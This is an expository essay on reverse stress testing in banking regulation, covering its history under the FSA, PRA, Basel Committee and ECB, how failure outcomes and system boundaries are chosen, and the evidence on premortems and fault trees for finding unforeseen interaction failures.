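# Reverse stress testing as a way to find unforeseen interaction failures

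## What reverse stress testing is and where it came from

Reverse stress testing is a method of risk analysis that starts from a failure and works backward to the events that could cause it. British and international banking regulators took it up in 2009, during the financial crisis, to supplement the ordinary stress test, in which analysts choose some bad events and then work out the damage. It appealed partly because working backward might reveal dangers that arise from how several things affect one another, which tests of one shock at a time tend to miss. If it can do that for banks, it might do the same elsewhere, such as where many AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) act on one another's output.

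An ordinary, or forward, stress test is commonly described as an evaluation of a bank's finances under "a severe but plausible scenario", as in the Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009). A scenario is a described set of events. A reverse stress test starts from a specified failure, such as insolvency or a breach of the legal minimum of capital, and analysts look for a scenario that would cause it.

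### One bank, tested in both directions

A hypothetical bank has £100 billion of assets and £6 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. It borrows £40 billion overnight from other institutions and has to renew those loans every morning. Its assets include £15 billion of complicated mortgage securities.

In a forward test, the bank's analysts suppose house prices fall by a fifth and unemployment jumps. They feed these changes into a loss function (the rule that turns changes in prices, rates and so on into a loss) and get a loss of £2 billion. That leaves £4 billion of capital, and the bank passes.

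In a reverse test, they start with a morning when the overnight lenders refuse to renew the £40 billion, and ask what could cause it. A loss of more than £6 billion would, so they can look for a housing crash deep enough to produce one. Lenders could also refuse if a rival with similar securities failed and, for a week, nobody would quote a price for such securities. The lenders cannot tell whether the bank has lost £2 billion or £10 billion, so each sensibly keeps its cash. The bank then fails with £4 billion of capital still on its books, after the same loss that it survived in the forward test.

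Let L(x) be the loss in scenario x. A forward test picks x and computes L(x), which is a single number. A reverse test picks a loss ℓ and looks for every x with L(x) ≥ ℓ. There may be a great many of these, and there is no guarantee that the search will find the ones that matter. In the example, L describes what happens to the bank's assets and leaves out its lenders, so even a thorough search through L would miss the rival's collapse and the lenders' doubts unless someone had first thought to include the lenders.

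### How the crisis produced the requirement

Complaints about forward tests predate the crisis. In October 2006, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, sent the chief executives of large firms the results of its *Stress Testing Thematic Review*. The trade-press report *Banks should improve stress testing, says UK FSA* quotes the FSA as saying, "We were struck by how mild the firm-wide stress events were". The FSA found that few firms were looking for scenarios bad enough to force a dividend cut.

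An early proposal for a reverse test came from the financial industry. CRMPG III, a group of senior bankers and fund managers led by Gerald Corrigan of Goldman Sachs and Douglas Flint of HSBC, published *Containing Systemic Risk* on 6 August 2008, less than six weeks before Lehman Brothers, which had a member in the group, went bankrupt. The group complained that anyone who dislikes the result of a forward test can dispute its assumptions and ignore it. It suggested an additional exercise in which a firm assumes it has just lost many billions of dollars, then works backward from the positions it actually holds to see how that could have happened. The group thought that if the loss is truly large, the sequence of events will very probably have to include contagion, meaning trouble that spreads from one firm or market to the next.

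This is still the best reason to expect a reverse stress test to reveal interactions, but no trial has tested the argument. It holds only if no single exposure is large enough to make the firm fail. A bank that has one enormous borrower, or that imagines a large fraud, can describe how it would fail without mentioning contagion.

The FSA consulted on its own version in December 2008, in CP08/24. According to *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the regulator found that firms assumed disruptions would be short and took too little account of how their risks depended on one another outside the trading book. It also suspected that managers had little reason to prepare for a market-wide disaster because they expected the authorities to step in. A new kind of test does less to correct that incentive problem than to correct a lack of imagination.

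Under the FSA's proposal, firms would have to identify the scenarios most likely to make their business plan unviable. The FSA linked this to the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm, which can come well before its capital runs out. According to Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing*, the FSA said it was not pursuing a "zero-failure" policy. It wanted a troubled firm to survive long enough to regain the market's confidence, or to be restructured, taken over or wound down in an orderly way.

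The UK Actuarial Profession's response, *FSA Consultation Paper 08/24* (2009), called the name "somewhat misleading" and preferred "business model stress test". The actuaries also saw no case for including insurers, because the many insurers that had closed to new business and were only paying out on old policies had generally kept their reinsurers without trouble. This seems a fair point, since a loss of confidence that makes a bank fail within days need not do the same to an insurer. The FSA nevertheless included most insurers.

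The FSA announced the final policy, PS09/20, on 11 December 2009 and gave firms a year to prepare (Langton, 2009, *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*). The rule took effect on 14 December 2010 for banks, building societies and insurers, and on 28 March 2011 for the larger investment firms, according to the FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers to firms' questions. The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* contains the text of the rule (the Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA, took over the supervision of banks from the FSA in 2013). A firm had to "test its business plan to failure" and judge how likely the events it found were. If the risk of failure was higher than the firm was willing to bear, it had to address it. Senior management or the governing body had to approve the exercise at least once a year.

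Hamilton (2010) explained in *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime* that the main purpose was better planning and risk management, and that the level of capital was a separate matter. A firm that found an alarming scenario did not automatically have to hold more capital for it, which should have made it easier to be candid. The FSA might also compare the submissions of many firms to look for a common cause, such as the failure of a supplier to which several of them had outsourced the same service. A firm working alone has no good way to see how many others rely on its supplier.

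### Basel's diagnosis, and the claim in Principle 9

National supervisors agree on standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and each then writes them into its own rules. The committee published its principles on 20 May 2009, between the FSA's consultation and final policy. The principles open by describing what had gone wrong with banks' stress tests.

Before the crisis, banks' stress tests assumed losses that were far too small. The Basel Committee found that a "severe" scenario typically cost a bank no more than a quarter's earnings, and often much less. Most models assumed that past statistical relationships would hold, and after a long calm period the historical data showed little risk. Those relationships broke down in the crisis, which the Committee attributed largely to feedback, where an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. When prices fall, for example,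 other institutions respond, and their responses affect prices and the supply of loans. The banks' models mostly left this out. Extreme reactions are rare, so they carry little weight in historical data, and managers did not use their judgement to compensate.

Some people inside the banks did foresee more, but risk managers found it hard to persuade senior managers to consider harsher scenarios, and boards often regarded extreme or innovative ones as implausible. Before the crisis, most senior managers also saw little value in reverse testing because the event being tested seemed so remote. Information wasn't shared well at lower levels either. At some banks, the retail lenders were cutting back on subprime mortgages while the traders remained optimistic about securities made from the same loans.

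In Principle 9, the Committee answered that a bank should determine which scenarios could threaten its viability, "and thereby uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks". The Committee thus treated the discovery of interactions as a consequence of searching backward, but it offered little to support this. It reported that some banks claimed success in using such tests to find vulnerabilities and risk concentrations. Those banks were judging their own work, and a concentration (too much riding on one borrower or one market) is simpler than an interaction. The Committee's example is a bank with a large holding of structured credit, which could have asked what would produce losses like those of the crisis and then checked whether its hedges would survive in a market where nobody was trading. But the Committee wrote this after the crisis, when everyone knew which outcome to start from.

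Boards that called every scenario implausible can't use that argument against the failure itself, because reverse stress testing assumes that it has happened. They can still reject each cause that the analysts propose. The FSA allowed this. It asked for "adverse but plausible events or confluences of events", told firms to narrow a wide set of scenarios to the most likely routes to failure, however improbable those were in absolute terms, and did not require them to record the scenarios they dropped as too unlikely. But an interaction that would surprise people looks improbable to them beforehand, so this filter could easily remove it.

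### The rules now

The Basel Committee has since replaced the 2009 text with its *Stress testing principles* (2018), dated 17 October 2018 and listed as "Current" on its website. In its press release, the Basel Committee (2018) explained that stress testing had become a core tool for supervisors as well as banks, and that it had streamlined the principles and set them at a high level so that they would fit different banks and countries. Its consolidated guidelines now describe the reverse test more mildly, saying that it "helps to understand underlying risks and vulnerabilities" and to identify scenarios that could threaten resilience. That description includes nothing equivalent to the older phrase about interactions among risks.

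In the UK, the binding rule is in the PRA's rulebook, and the supervisory statement SS31/15 sets out what the regulator expects. Its fourth chapter is the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015), whose wording of 11 May 2023 keeps most of the FSA's guidance, including the definition of failure as the point where the market loses confidence. But the FSA said a firm "should" consider scenarios in which the failure of a major counterparty, or market disruption after another large failure, brings it down, and the PRA says only that it "could". The part of the guidance that deals most directly with other institutions is therefore now optional for most firms. An exception is ring-fenced banks, the retail arms that UK law separates from the rest of their groups, which the PRA expects to consider the failure of group companies outside the ring-fence.

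The European Banking Authority issues the corresponding guidelines for banks in the European Union. As early as 2011, the FSA named it and the Basel Committee as bodies through which the requirement was reaching banks elsewhere. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, chose a reverse stress test for its 2026 exercise.

### Interaction failures, and how they go unforeseen

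An interaction failure is a failure produced by how several systems or firms affect one another, even though each works as designed on its own. The Basel Committee traces a long example from the 2007–09 crisis step by step. Mortgage defaults pushed down the prices of collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of loans and other debts) and exposed flaws in the models that banks used to price them. Since nobody was sure what the securities were worth, firms pulled back from creating and trading them, which left banks holding loans they had planned to sell. Banks didn't know which other banks had losses, so they lent less to one another and hoarded cash. Firms that needed to reduce risk sold whatever they still could, which spread the trouble to markets unrelated to mortgages. Much of this was caution, and a treasurer who hoarded cash in those conditions was doing the job properly.

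"Unforeseen" can mean quite different things here, and a method that copes with one may be useless against another.

Sometimes a component is missing from the analysts' list. Many banks had set up separate companies, off their balance sheets, to hold structured credit. They often had no legal duty to rescue these companies, but letting them collapse would have ruined the bank's reputation. The Committee found that stress tests did not adequately capture this reputational obligation, and thought that better tests might have kept the exposures from building up. CRMPG III describes a more general version of the problem, in which some firms' systems never aggregated certain exposures because people regarded them as outside the firm's risk. A calculation that runs over the list cannot find an unlisted component, but a discussion can bring it up if someone who knows about it takes part.

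In other cases every component is on the list, but nobody has considered the combination. Banks knew that they owned risky securities and had bought protection on them from specialist insurers known as monolines. As the Basel Committee recounts, some of the securities went bad just as the monolines' own finances deteriorated, so the protection weakened when the banks needed it. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations. Thirty risk factors (quantities that can move and cause losses) make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which is too many for a committee to discuss. A computer can go through them all, provided somebody has specified how the factors act together.

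The remaining possibility is a reaction that nobody expected. The analysts know the components, and perhaps even the combination, but some institution responds in a way they had assumed it would not. Before the crisis, banks assumed in their tests that markets in structured products would stay open or soon reopen. The invented bank above fails in the same way. Its analysts knew about the lenders, the securities and the rival, but they would have had to guess that the lenders would leave because there had been no prices for a week. A list of risk factors does not contain that guess, since it concerns what other people will do once the factors have moved, and those people may not know in advance themselves.

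## Choosing the failure and the limits of the system studied

Before a backward search can start, analysts have to decide what counts as the failure and where to draw the system boundary, which separates what the search allows to change from what it holds fixed. If they get either decision wrong, they may be unable to find the cause that matters, even if they do everything afterwards correctly.

### What counts as failure

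The FSA let each firm define its own failure, provided the definition amounted to a loss of market confidence that would make the firm's counterparties (the institutions on the other side of its loans and trades) unwilling to deal with it or give it capital. The PRA's *SS31/15* (2015) gives the example of existing shareholders refusing to put in new money. For insurers, the FSA also mentioned earlier trigger points, such as an adverse audit opinion, because these could start a decline that nobody could stop.

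In its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) defined failure as a fall of at least 300 basis points (three percentage points) in a bank's CET1 ratio, somewhat more than the typical fall in past crises. The CET1 ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Each of 110 banks had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would cause such a fall.

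The choice of failure determines what the analysts have to explain, as the hypothetical bank with £6 billion of capital and £40 billion of overnight loans shows. If its risk-weighted assets are £50 billion and all its capital is of the highest quality, its CET1 ratio is 12%. A loss of £1.5 billion, with risk-weighted assets unchanged, lowers the ratio to 9% and meets the ECB's target. The housing slump in the forward test cost the bank £2 billion, so a somewhat milder slump would be enough. The analysts can report that scenario, in which no lender has to leave, and stop. If failure instead means that the overnight lenders refuse to renew their loans, the analysts have to explain why lenders would do that to a bank that still has plenty of capital.

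No single ratio separates survival from failure, because the bank's ratio is 8% both when it survives the housing slump and when it fails after its rival's collapse. The PRA may ask a firm to state the level of financial resources at which it would fail, assuming the adverse events the firm has identified come true. Tying the figure to those events seems right, because the figure might be close to zero in a housing slump and more than £4 billion when a similar bank has just failed.

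Defining failure as a set fall in capital has advantages over defining it as a loss of market confidence. A supervisor can compare 110 banks that all aimed at the same fall, and can check whether the losses in each submission add up. By the FSA's definition, which depends on confidence, a bank that is insolvent after losing £7 billion on loans no outsider has examined has not failed while the market still trusts it. The definition also makes it easy to write a scenario from which nobody learns anything, such as "a false rumour spreads and the lenders leave".

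The ECB's results show what a capital target can leave out. Risks such as cyberattacks and supplier failures did not count toward the 300 basis points, so banks listed them separately. Liquidity, the ability to pay out cash on demand, hardly suffered in most banks' scenarios. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would need over 30 days of stress, and the rules require at least 100%. The median bank started at 186% and still had 163% after a year of simulated crisis. The ECB pointed to weaknesses in how banks model the link between capital losses and funding, which probably explain most of this small decline. But a bank could also meet the capital target without any funding trouble, so the target gave it no reason to examine funding more closely.

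Analysts can make a confidence-based outcome more precise by stating who withdraws, how much and by when. Let W(x) be the funding that lenders withdraw in one day in scenario x. If the hypothetical bank can raise £10 billion in a day, it fails when W(x) exceeds £10 billion. Withdrawals by about a quarter of its overnight lenders would be enough. Analysts can then search for every x in which W(x) exceeds this limit, just as they would search for losses above a threshold. But W is much harder to write down than the loss function L, because each lender's decision depends partly on what it expects the other lenders to do.

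The time limit also affects which failures analysts find. The FSA asked firms to look three to five years ahead and to consider both sudden and slow failures. It accepted scenarios in which a firm takes too little risk and loses its business to competitors. Analysts who consider only failures that happen within days will miss such scenarios, but if they allow five years, they may spend most of their effort on gradual decline.

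The test's designers must also decide whether failure comes before or after the bank has tried to save itself. The FSA counted a scenario only if the firm failed despite its management actions, the steps it plans to take under stress, such as selling assets or cutting dividends. In the ECB's exercise, banks first reached the target and then described the actions that would repair the damage. About 40% planned to sell portfolios or other assets, and the ECB warned that such plans may work less well when many banks carry them out at once. The FSA's version is better for finding interactions because a bank that relies on asset sales has to find a situation in which the sales don't save it, and a natural one is that many other banks are selling at the same time.

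### Starting from a cause, a consequence or an impact

The FSA noted that real failures run from cause to consequence to impact, but said a firm could start its scenario at any of the three. In its example, the cause was that market participants see the firm is over-exposed to a very risky sector. The consequence might be that counterparties refuse to deal with the firm, or offer terms so harsh that it cannot make money. The impact might be that the firm can't take on new business and loses its revenue.

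Allowing the exercise to start from a cause fits badly with its purpose. Suppose a bank rents an AI model from an outside company to check payments for fraud, and writes down its failure outcome as "our model provider fails". The bank then only has to work out which services stop, for how long, and what this costs. That is a forward stress test, because the wording already names the cause of the failure.

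Suppose the bank instead writes, "for two days we cannot tell genuine payments from fraudulent ones". The provider's failure is now one of several possible causes, and some of the others can occur while the provider is working normally. For example, an update might make the model slightly more likely to classify payments as fraud, so that it blocks some genuine ones. The customers' software automatically resends those payments. Repeated attempts look like fraud, so the model blocks more of them, and the customers' software resends still more. Each system works as its makers intended, and an analysis that started from the provider's failure would not have found this loop.

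Starting from an impact allows for the widest range of causes, but it also requires the most searching. "Revenue dries up", for example, could follow from a fraud, a lost licence, a war or a better competitor. The impact therefore needs a defined size and duration to be workable. UK regulators take the same approach to impact tolerances, which are limits on disruption to an important service, whatever the cause.

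The FSA recognised in one case that an obvious cause of failure can lead a firm to overlook others. It accepted that an overseas parent's failure might be the most relevant scenario for a UK subsidiary that relied wholly on that parent to survive. But it told the subsidiary to look for local causes as well, such as an operational failure that affected only the UK firm.

The chosen outcome can also restrict the causes without this being obvious. The ECB specified the fall in capital and also required that geopolitical events cause it. It had a good reason, since it wanted to know how well banks understood geopolitical risk. But a bank that was most likely to lose three percentage points through a large fraud or a domestic property slump had no reason to report that risk.

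### Where the system ends

Events outside the system boundary can still hurt the bank. Analysts who draw the boundary around their own firm can write a scenario in which a rival collapses, but they hold fixed how everyone else responds afterwards.

The PRA's rulebook requires a member of a UK consolidation group (companies that the regulator also assesses together) to test both itself alone and the group as a whole. Each test can reveal problems that the other misses. Suppose the hypothetical bank has lent £3 billion to a sister company. The loan disappears from the group's combined accounts because it is between members, but the bank alone could lose half its capital if the sister company failed to repay. Conversely, the FSA said that a single firm's test could leave out the group's unregulated companies, while the group's test had to include them. It also wanted the group's test to assess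 how trouble could spread between members, for instance through damage to their reputation.

The FSA made an exception for subsidiaries that mattered little to the group's risks and depended mainly on the group's solvency. They could submit a short note that referred to the group's test. This saves work, but it also means that nobody examines the group from the point of view of these subsidiaries, so the group's test could miss any trouble that starts in one of them.

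The rules are less strict beyond the group, since most firms may leave out the failure of a major counterparty. A firm that includes one starts its scenario with another institution's failure, but still has to assume how the surviving institutions will react. In the guidance on ordinary stress tests that takes effect in January 2027, the PRA (2026) goes further and tells firms to consider how their counterparties will behave, as well as feedback and second-order effects. But a bank can't see its rivals' books in any detail, so much of this will be guesswork, and holding the reactions fixed can make the eventual loss look far too small.

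The ECB also had to decide which reactions to allow. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support beyond what they had already approved. Excluding further support is prudent if the aim is to see whether banks can cope on their own, but it also prevents the test from finding failures caused by a rescue, for example when a government guarantees one group of banks and depositors move their money out of the others.

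A firm's reverse stress test also omits the harm the firm causes to others, because it concerns only the firm's own failure. The PRA does assess the risks that a firm poses to the financial system. But in the firm's own test, a bank that survives by hoarding cash and selling bonds into a falling market has not failed, even if its actions helped cause other firms to fail.

The UK rules define failure by what lenders and shareholders decide, but have the firm draw a boundary that excludes them from the system it studies. The analysts can state that the lenders leave, but they can't explain why from anything inside the boundary.

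| System boundary | An interaction failure it can contain | One it cannot contain |
|---|---|---|
| One legal entity | The treasury plans to raise cash from bonds that the trading desk has already pledged to someone else | A parent company in trouble withdraws cash from its subsidiary, whose weakness then worries the parent's lenders |
| A group | One member's losses frighten another member's depositors, and the parent cannot support both | Rival banks sell the same bonds at once and push the price down for one another |
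| A sector | Banks hoard cash because other banks are hoarding it | Banks hit by an outage all switch to the same backup supplier and overload it |
| A sector with its technology suppliers | The overloaded backup supplier slows down, and banks' software responds by sending it more requests | Customers see the delays and withdraw their money, which adds to the load |

A wider boundary is not always better. To fit a whole sector into one model, analysts usually have to reduce each bank to a few figures, which leaves out details such as two desks counting on the same bonds. They also need data on the whole sector, which normally only a supervisor holds. Nobody may hold the equivalent data on technology suppliers, since a bank may not know which companies its own suppliers depend on.

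Widening the system can also change which failure to study. If the system is a sector, the failure worth studying may be that businesses cannot make payments for two days. That could happen without any bank failing, and then 110 separate tests of business failure would all miss it.

### Signs of a poor choice

Some poor choices become obvious once the scenarios are written. The ECB was suspicious of banks that needed implausibly severe shocks to reach the target. It thought that such a bank either took little risk or had models that responded too weakly to the scenario. The boundary of the system could also be the cause. If other institutions' reactions would cause much of the damage in a real crisis, but the analysts hold those reactions fixed, the initial shock has to cause all the damage and will look implausibly large.

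The ECB also found that some banks used scenarios with no clear connection to the portfolios that were most important to them and most vulnerable to geopolitical events. A numerical target makes this mismatch easy, because any loss of the right size meets it.

If every scenario starts with the same event, the wording of the outcome probably implies a cause. The FSA wanted to hear about near misses, in which the firm survived but serious problems came to light. A large number of near misses suggests that the analysts have chosen too extreme a failure.

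The clearest sign of a boundary in the wrong place is a decisive step that nobody can explain. If the scenario depends on "lenders lose confidence" and the analysts cannot say which lenders or what they had seen, the cause is outside the system they chose to study.

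## Working backward by expert judgement

After analysts choose a failure and a system boundary, someone has to name possible causes. The FSA told firms to describe every scenario in words before adding numbers, so even a bank with elaborate models depends on how well a few people can reason from a failure to its causes. The FSA also accepted that smaller firms might continue to rely mainly on judgement.

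### From a failure to events that someone could observe

A facilitator opens the workshop by stating the failure as something that has already happened. For the hypothetical bank, the statement might be "On Tuesday morning our overnight lenders took back £20 billion, and we could not pay them." The psychologist Gary Klein has the leader pretend to look into a crystal ball that shows a fiasco but not its cause (Klein, 2003, *The Pre-Mortem*).

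Each participant then writes down causes without consulting the others. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022), a set of procedures for running expert panels, has the experts explain a failure separately before they discuss it. It also suggests anonymous answers where people might follow the crowd or defer to a dominant colleague. In the bank's workshop, the treasurer writes that lenders thought the bank had lost billions. The head of trading writes that nobody would quote a price for its mortgage securities. Someone from the computer department writes that a fault stopped the bank from pledging those securities as collateral.

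For each answer, the facilitator asks what would have to be true for it to happen. Lenders might think the bank had lost billions because it had announced a huge loss, or because they had reason to suspect one and no way to check. The failure of a rival that held similar securities would make them suspicious. The group keeps asking until it reaches events that someone could observe and date. "Lenders lose confidence" is too vague, but "a rival files for bankruptcy" and "no dealer quotes a price for five days" are specific enough.

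The facilitator then compares the chains of causes and looks for events that occur in more than one. In the treasurer's chain, lenders cannot check the bank's losses because the securities have no prices, and the head of trading also wrote down the missing prices. Without prices, it is also hard to borrow against the securities. Neither participant had described this whole sequence, so combining their answers is the workshop's best chance of finding an interaction failure. This only works if both participants attend. Before the crisis, a workshop of traders alone would have missed the retail lenders' doubts about subprime mortgages.

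Finally, the group ranks the chains. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge a hypothetical event more likely after explaining how it could happen, so it is better for people to rank chains they did not write.

### The premortem

Project managers use a shorter version of this exercise, which Klein named the premortem. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and the team members spend a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The standard version does not trace each reason back to observable events.

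Klein values the premortem as much for encouraging candour as for prompting imagination. He thinks projects often fail because people with doubts keep quiet during planning, and that they can speak up more easily once the leader has told them to assume the project has failed. In one of his examples, a team was building algorithms to help the military plan air campaigns. A member who had said nothing in the long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

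In that story, people in the room already knew both the problem and the solution. The premortem was valuable because it got the information to those who needed it, but nobody had to think of anything new. It is less clear that the exercise helps when nobody in the room knows about the danger.

### Fault trees

Engineers organise the answers more formally in a fault tree, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. An analyst puts the failure at the top and breaks it down into causes. An OR gate connects the causes if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate connects them if all of them have to occur. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

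Suppose that the hypothetical bank has £10 billion to hand when its lenders want £20 billion back. It plans to borrow the other £10 billion against its mortgage securities. Its tree has four basic events:

- L: the bank announces a loss of more than £6 billion.
- R: a rival with similar securities fails.
- P: nobody quotes a price for the securities.
- C: a computer fault stops the bank from pledging them.

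The lenders withdraw if L happens, or if R and P happen together. The emergency borrowing fails if either P or C happens. The bank fails only if the lenders withdraw and the borrowing fails, so:

failure = (L OR (R AND P)) AND (P OR C)

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the failure. It is minimal if removing any one of its events makes it insufficient. Multiplying out the formula gives four cut sets: L with P, L with C, R with P, and R with both P and C. The last isn't minimal, because R and P are enough without C. That leaves three minimal cut sets: {L, P}, {L, C} and {R, P}.

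The set {R, P} is the interesting one because the lack of prices helps to scare off the lenders and also blocks the borrowing that was supposed to protect the bank if they left. That borrowing is therefore not a separate line of defence, though the treasurer may have counted it as one. The problem is easy to see in a tree this small, and a computer can find every case where one event defeats several protections in a tree with hundreds of events.

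The probabilities are easier to get wrong. If R and P each have a 1% chance in a given year and are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But a rival's failure can make dealers stop quoting prices. If it does so half the time, the chance of both is at least 1 in 200, which is fifty times as high. The minimal cut sets are the same either way, so the analyst has to know about the connection and include it in the calculation.

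An ordinary fault tree also cannot represent a loop, because each event can only be a cause of the events above it. An analyst could include the earlier loop of blocked and resent payments as a single event, "resent payments overwhelm the model", but would have to know about the loop first. Fault trees are therefore much more useful for finding combinations of events that people have already listed than for finding reactions that nobody expected.

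### Which scenarios survive the narrowing

A good workshop produces far more scenarios than a board can read. The FSA had firms narrow their scenarios to the most relevant, severe and plausible ones, and expected larger and more complex firms to submit more of them.

Firms could rank the scenarios instead of estimating their probabilities. They had to document how they chose scenarios, and the FSA suggested that an optional record of the rejected ones might be useful in later exercises. The FSA also expected boards to suggest events that could cause failure and to challenge the results.

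There is a sensible argument for filtering scenarios by likelihood. A firm can't prepare for everything, and if two scenarios would do equal damage, it should normally deal with the more likely one first. Without some filter, a workshop could overlook its best ideas among hundreds of silly ones.

But the filter probably does discard unfamiliar scenarios. People judge likelihood partly by how easily they can think of examples, so they rate a housing crash as more likely than a sequence of events that has never happened. Even with accurate estimates, ranking scenarios one at a time would put interactions at a disadvantage. Suppose that a housing crash has a 1 in 500 chance of making a bank fail in a given year, and that each of the 435 pairs of the bank's thirty risk factors has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Every pair ranks far below the crash, so the bank drops them all. But if the pairs rarely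 cause failure in the same year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 in 230, roughly twice the chance that a housing crash does.

A firm could reduce this problem by grouping scenarios before it ranks them. Many unlikely pairs may share a feature, such as a protection that fails for the same reason the firm needs it. As a group, they might rank high enough to be kept, and one solution might work for several. The firm could also record why it rejected each scenario, so that somebody can check reasons such as "our contract prevents this". "This has never happened" is a poor reason to reject a scenario, because it is true of every unprecedented failure.

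### Does assuming the failure produce more causes?

The most often cited evidence comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's *Back to the Future* (1989). According to *The premortem*, a review of research on the technique, people in that study gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

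Later authors have turned this into a much stronger claim. Klein wrote that imagining the event had already occurred improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, although the experiment measured the length of people's lists and did not test whether the reasons were correct. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) leaves out "correctly" but still describes the 30% as a gain in ability. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* reports a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

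It also isn't clear that the gain came from working backward. Mitchell and colleagues compared an outcome that people treated as certain with one they treated as possible, so the certainty may have produced the gain. If so, a forward exercise in which people are told the bank will certainly fail next year might work just as well. Results also depend on what the premortem is compared with. People who imagine a worst case sometimes give as many reasons as people doing a premortem, and sometimes fewer.

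Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) instead measured how confident people were in a plan. In their study, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. As *The premortem* recounts, the students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. The researchers attributed this to both the certainty of the failure and the focus on reasons for it. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. However, a board could regain its confidence just as easily with solutions that don't work.

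Other experiments have found a similar loss of confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In another experiment, with 43 students, group and individual premortems did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence. The sample is too small to establish that the two work equally well, and the result doesn't show which produces more causes. However, the paper cites an earlier meta-analysis in which groups came up with fewer unique ideas than individuals, which is a reason to have people write alone first.

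*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome, but they also made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Premortems did not make people more likely to act to improve their results.

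These participants were explaining their own imagined failures, so bank staff might respond differently. If they respond the same way, the bank's list will be full of external causes such as wars, hackers and failing rivals. An interaction failure usually also requires ordinary behaviour by the bank, such as hoarding cash or selling bonds. The facilitator could ask each participant what the bank did on the morning of the failure that followed its own rules but made things worse.

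### The missing branches

A long list may look complete when it isn't. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. On average they assigned about 8 to "all other problems".

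Other participants saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. Judging by the estimates for the full tree, they should have assigned about 47 failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14. When the researchers instead removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, the figure should have been about 61 but was 23. Experienced mechanics also greatly underestimated what was missing.

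Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, argued that some participants might have reassigned the missing causes to the remaining branches, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. If so, those participants had not forgotten the causes, and the experiment exaggerates how much they overlooked. Relying on such a tree at a bank would still be risky, because a reader might see a branch called "market risk" and assume that somebody had examined everything the name could cover.

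People can't judge whether a tree is complete just by looking at it. A better check is to have another group build a tree for the same failure without seeing the first. The two trees may well differ. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) notes that some methods of this kind have had low reliability in healthcare. Inconsistency is a defect when measuring a risk, but it helps here because each group may name causes that the other missed. Two groups from the same bank can still miss the same causes.

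### More causes, or causes that nobody knew?

A team can list more reasons for failure without thinking of any unfamiliar ones. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams, with 68 members in all, during a year-long project. The teams named an average of 17.8 unique reasons why their game might fail. Most concerned the familiar problems of poor execution of the design, poor communication and an overcomplicated game. Surprisingly few teams then simplified their game.

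Practitioners are often enthusiastic about premortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. This is useful evidence that the technique works in practice over a long period. But these were working projects rather than a controlled trial, and a risk that is new to a project's risk register may already be known to its engineers.

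The best evidence that premortems can find surprising causes comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016). A "black swan" is a hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic event. According to *The premortem*, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in randomly assigned teams of four to six. All the teams received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Each team learned either ordinary brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes.

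The plan came from a real project whose original planners had missed some serious risks. A panel of senior faculty members scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. The panel also checked which risks matched the ones the planners had missed. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both measures, and were better at finding the missed ones.

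This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, because the teams found risks that had surprised the planners. But those risks may not have been new to everyone. Some of the engineers may have seen similar problems elsewhere, and the panel would have had nothing to check a prediction against if the danger had never occurred. A torpedo is also much easier to understand than a financial system in which thousands of firms react to one another. The experiment supports using premortems to find causes that a particular group of planners has missed, but only weakly supports using them to find causes that are new to everyone.

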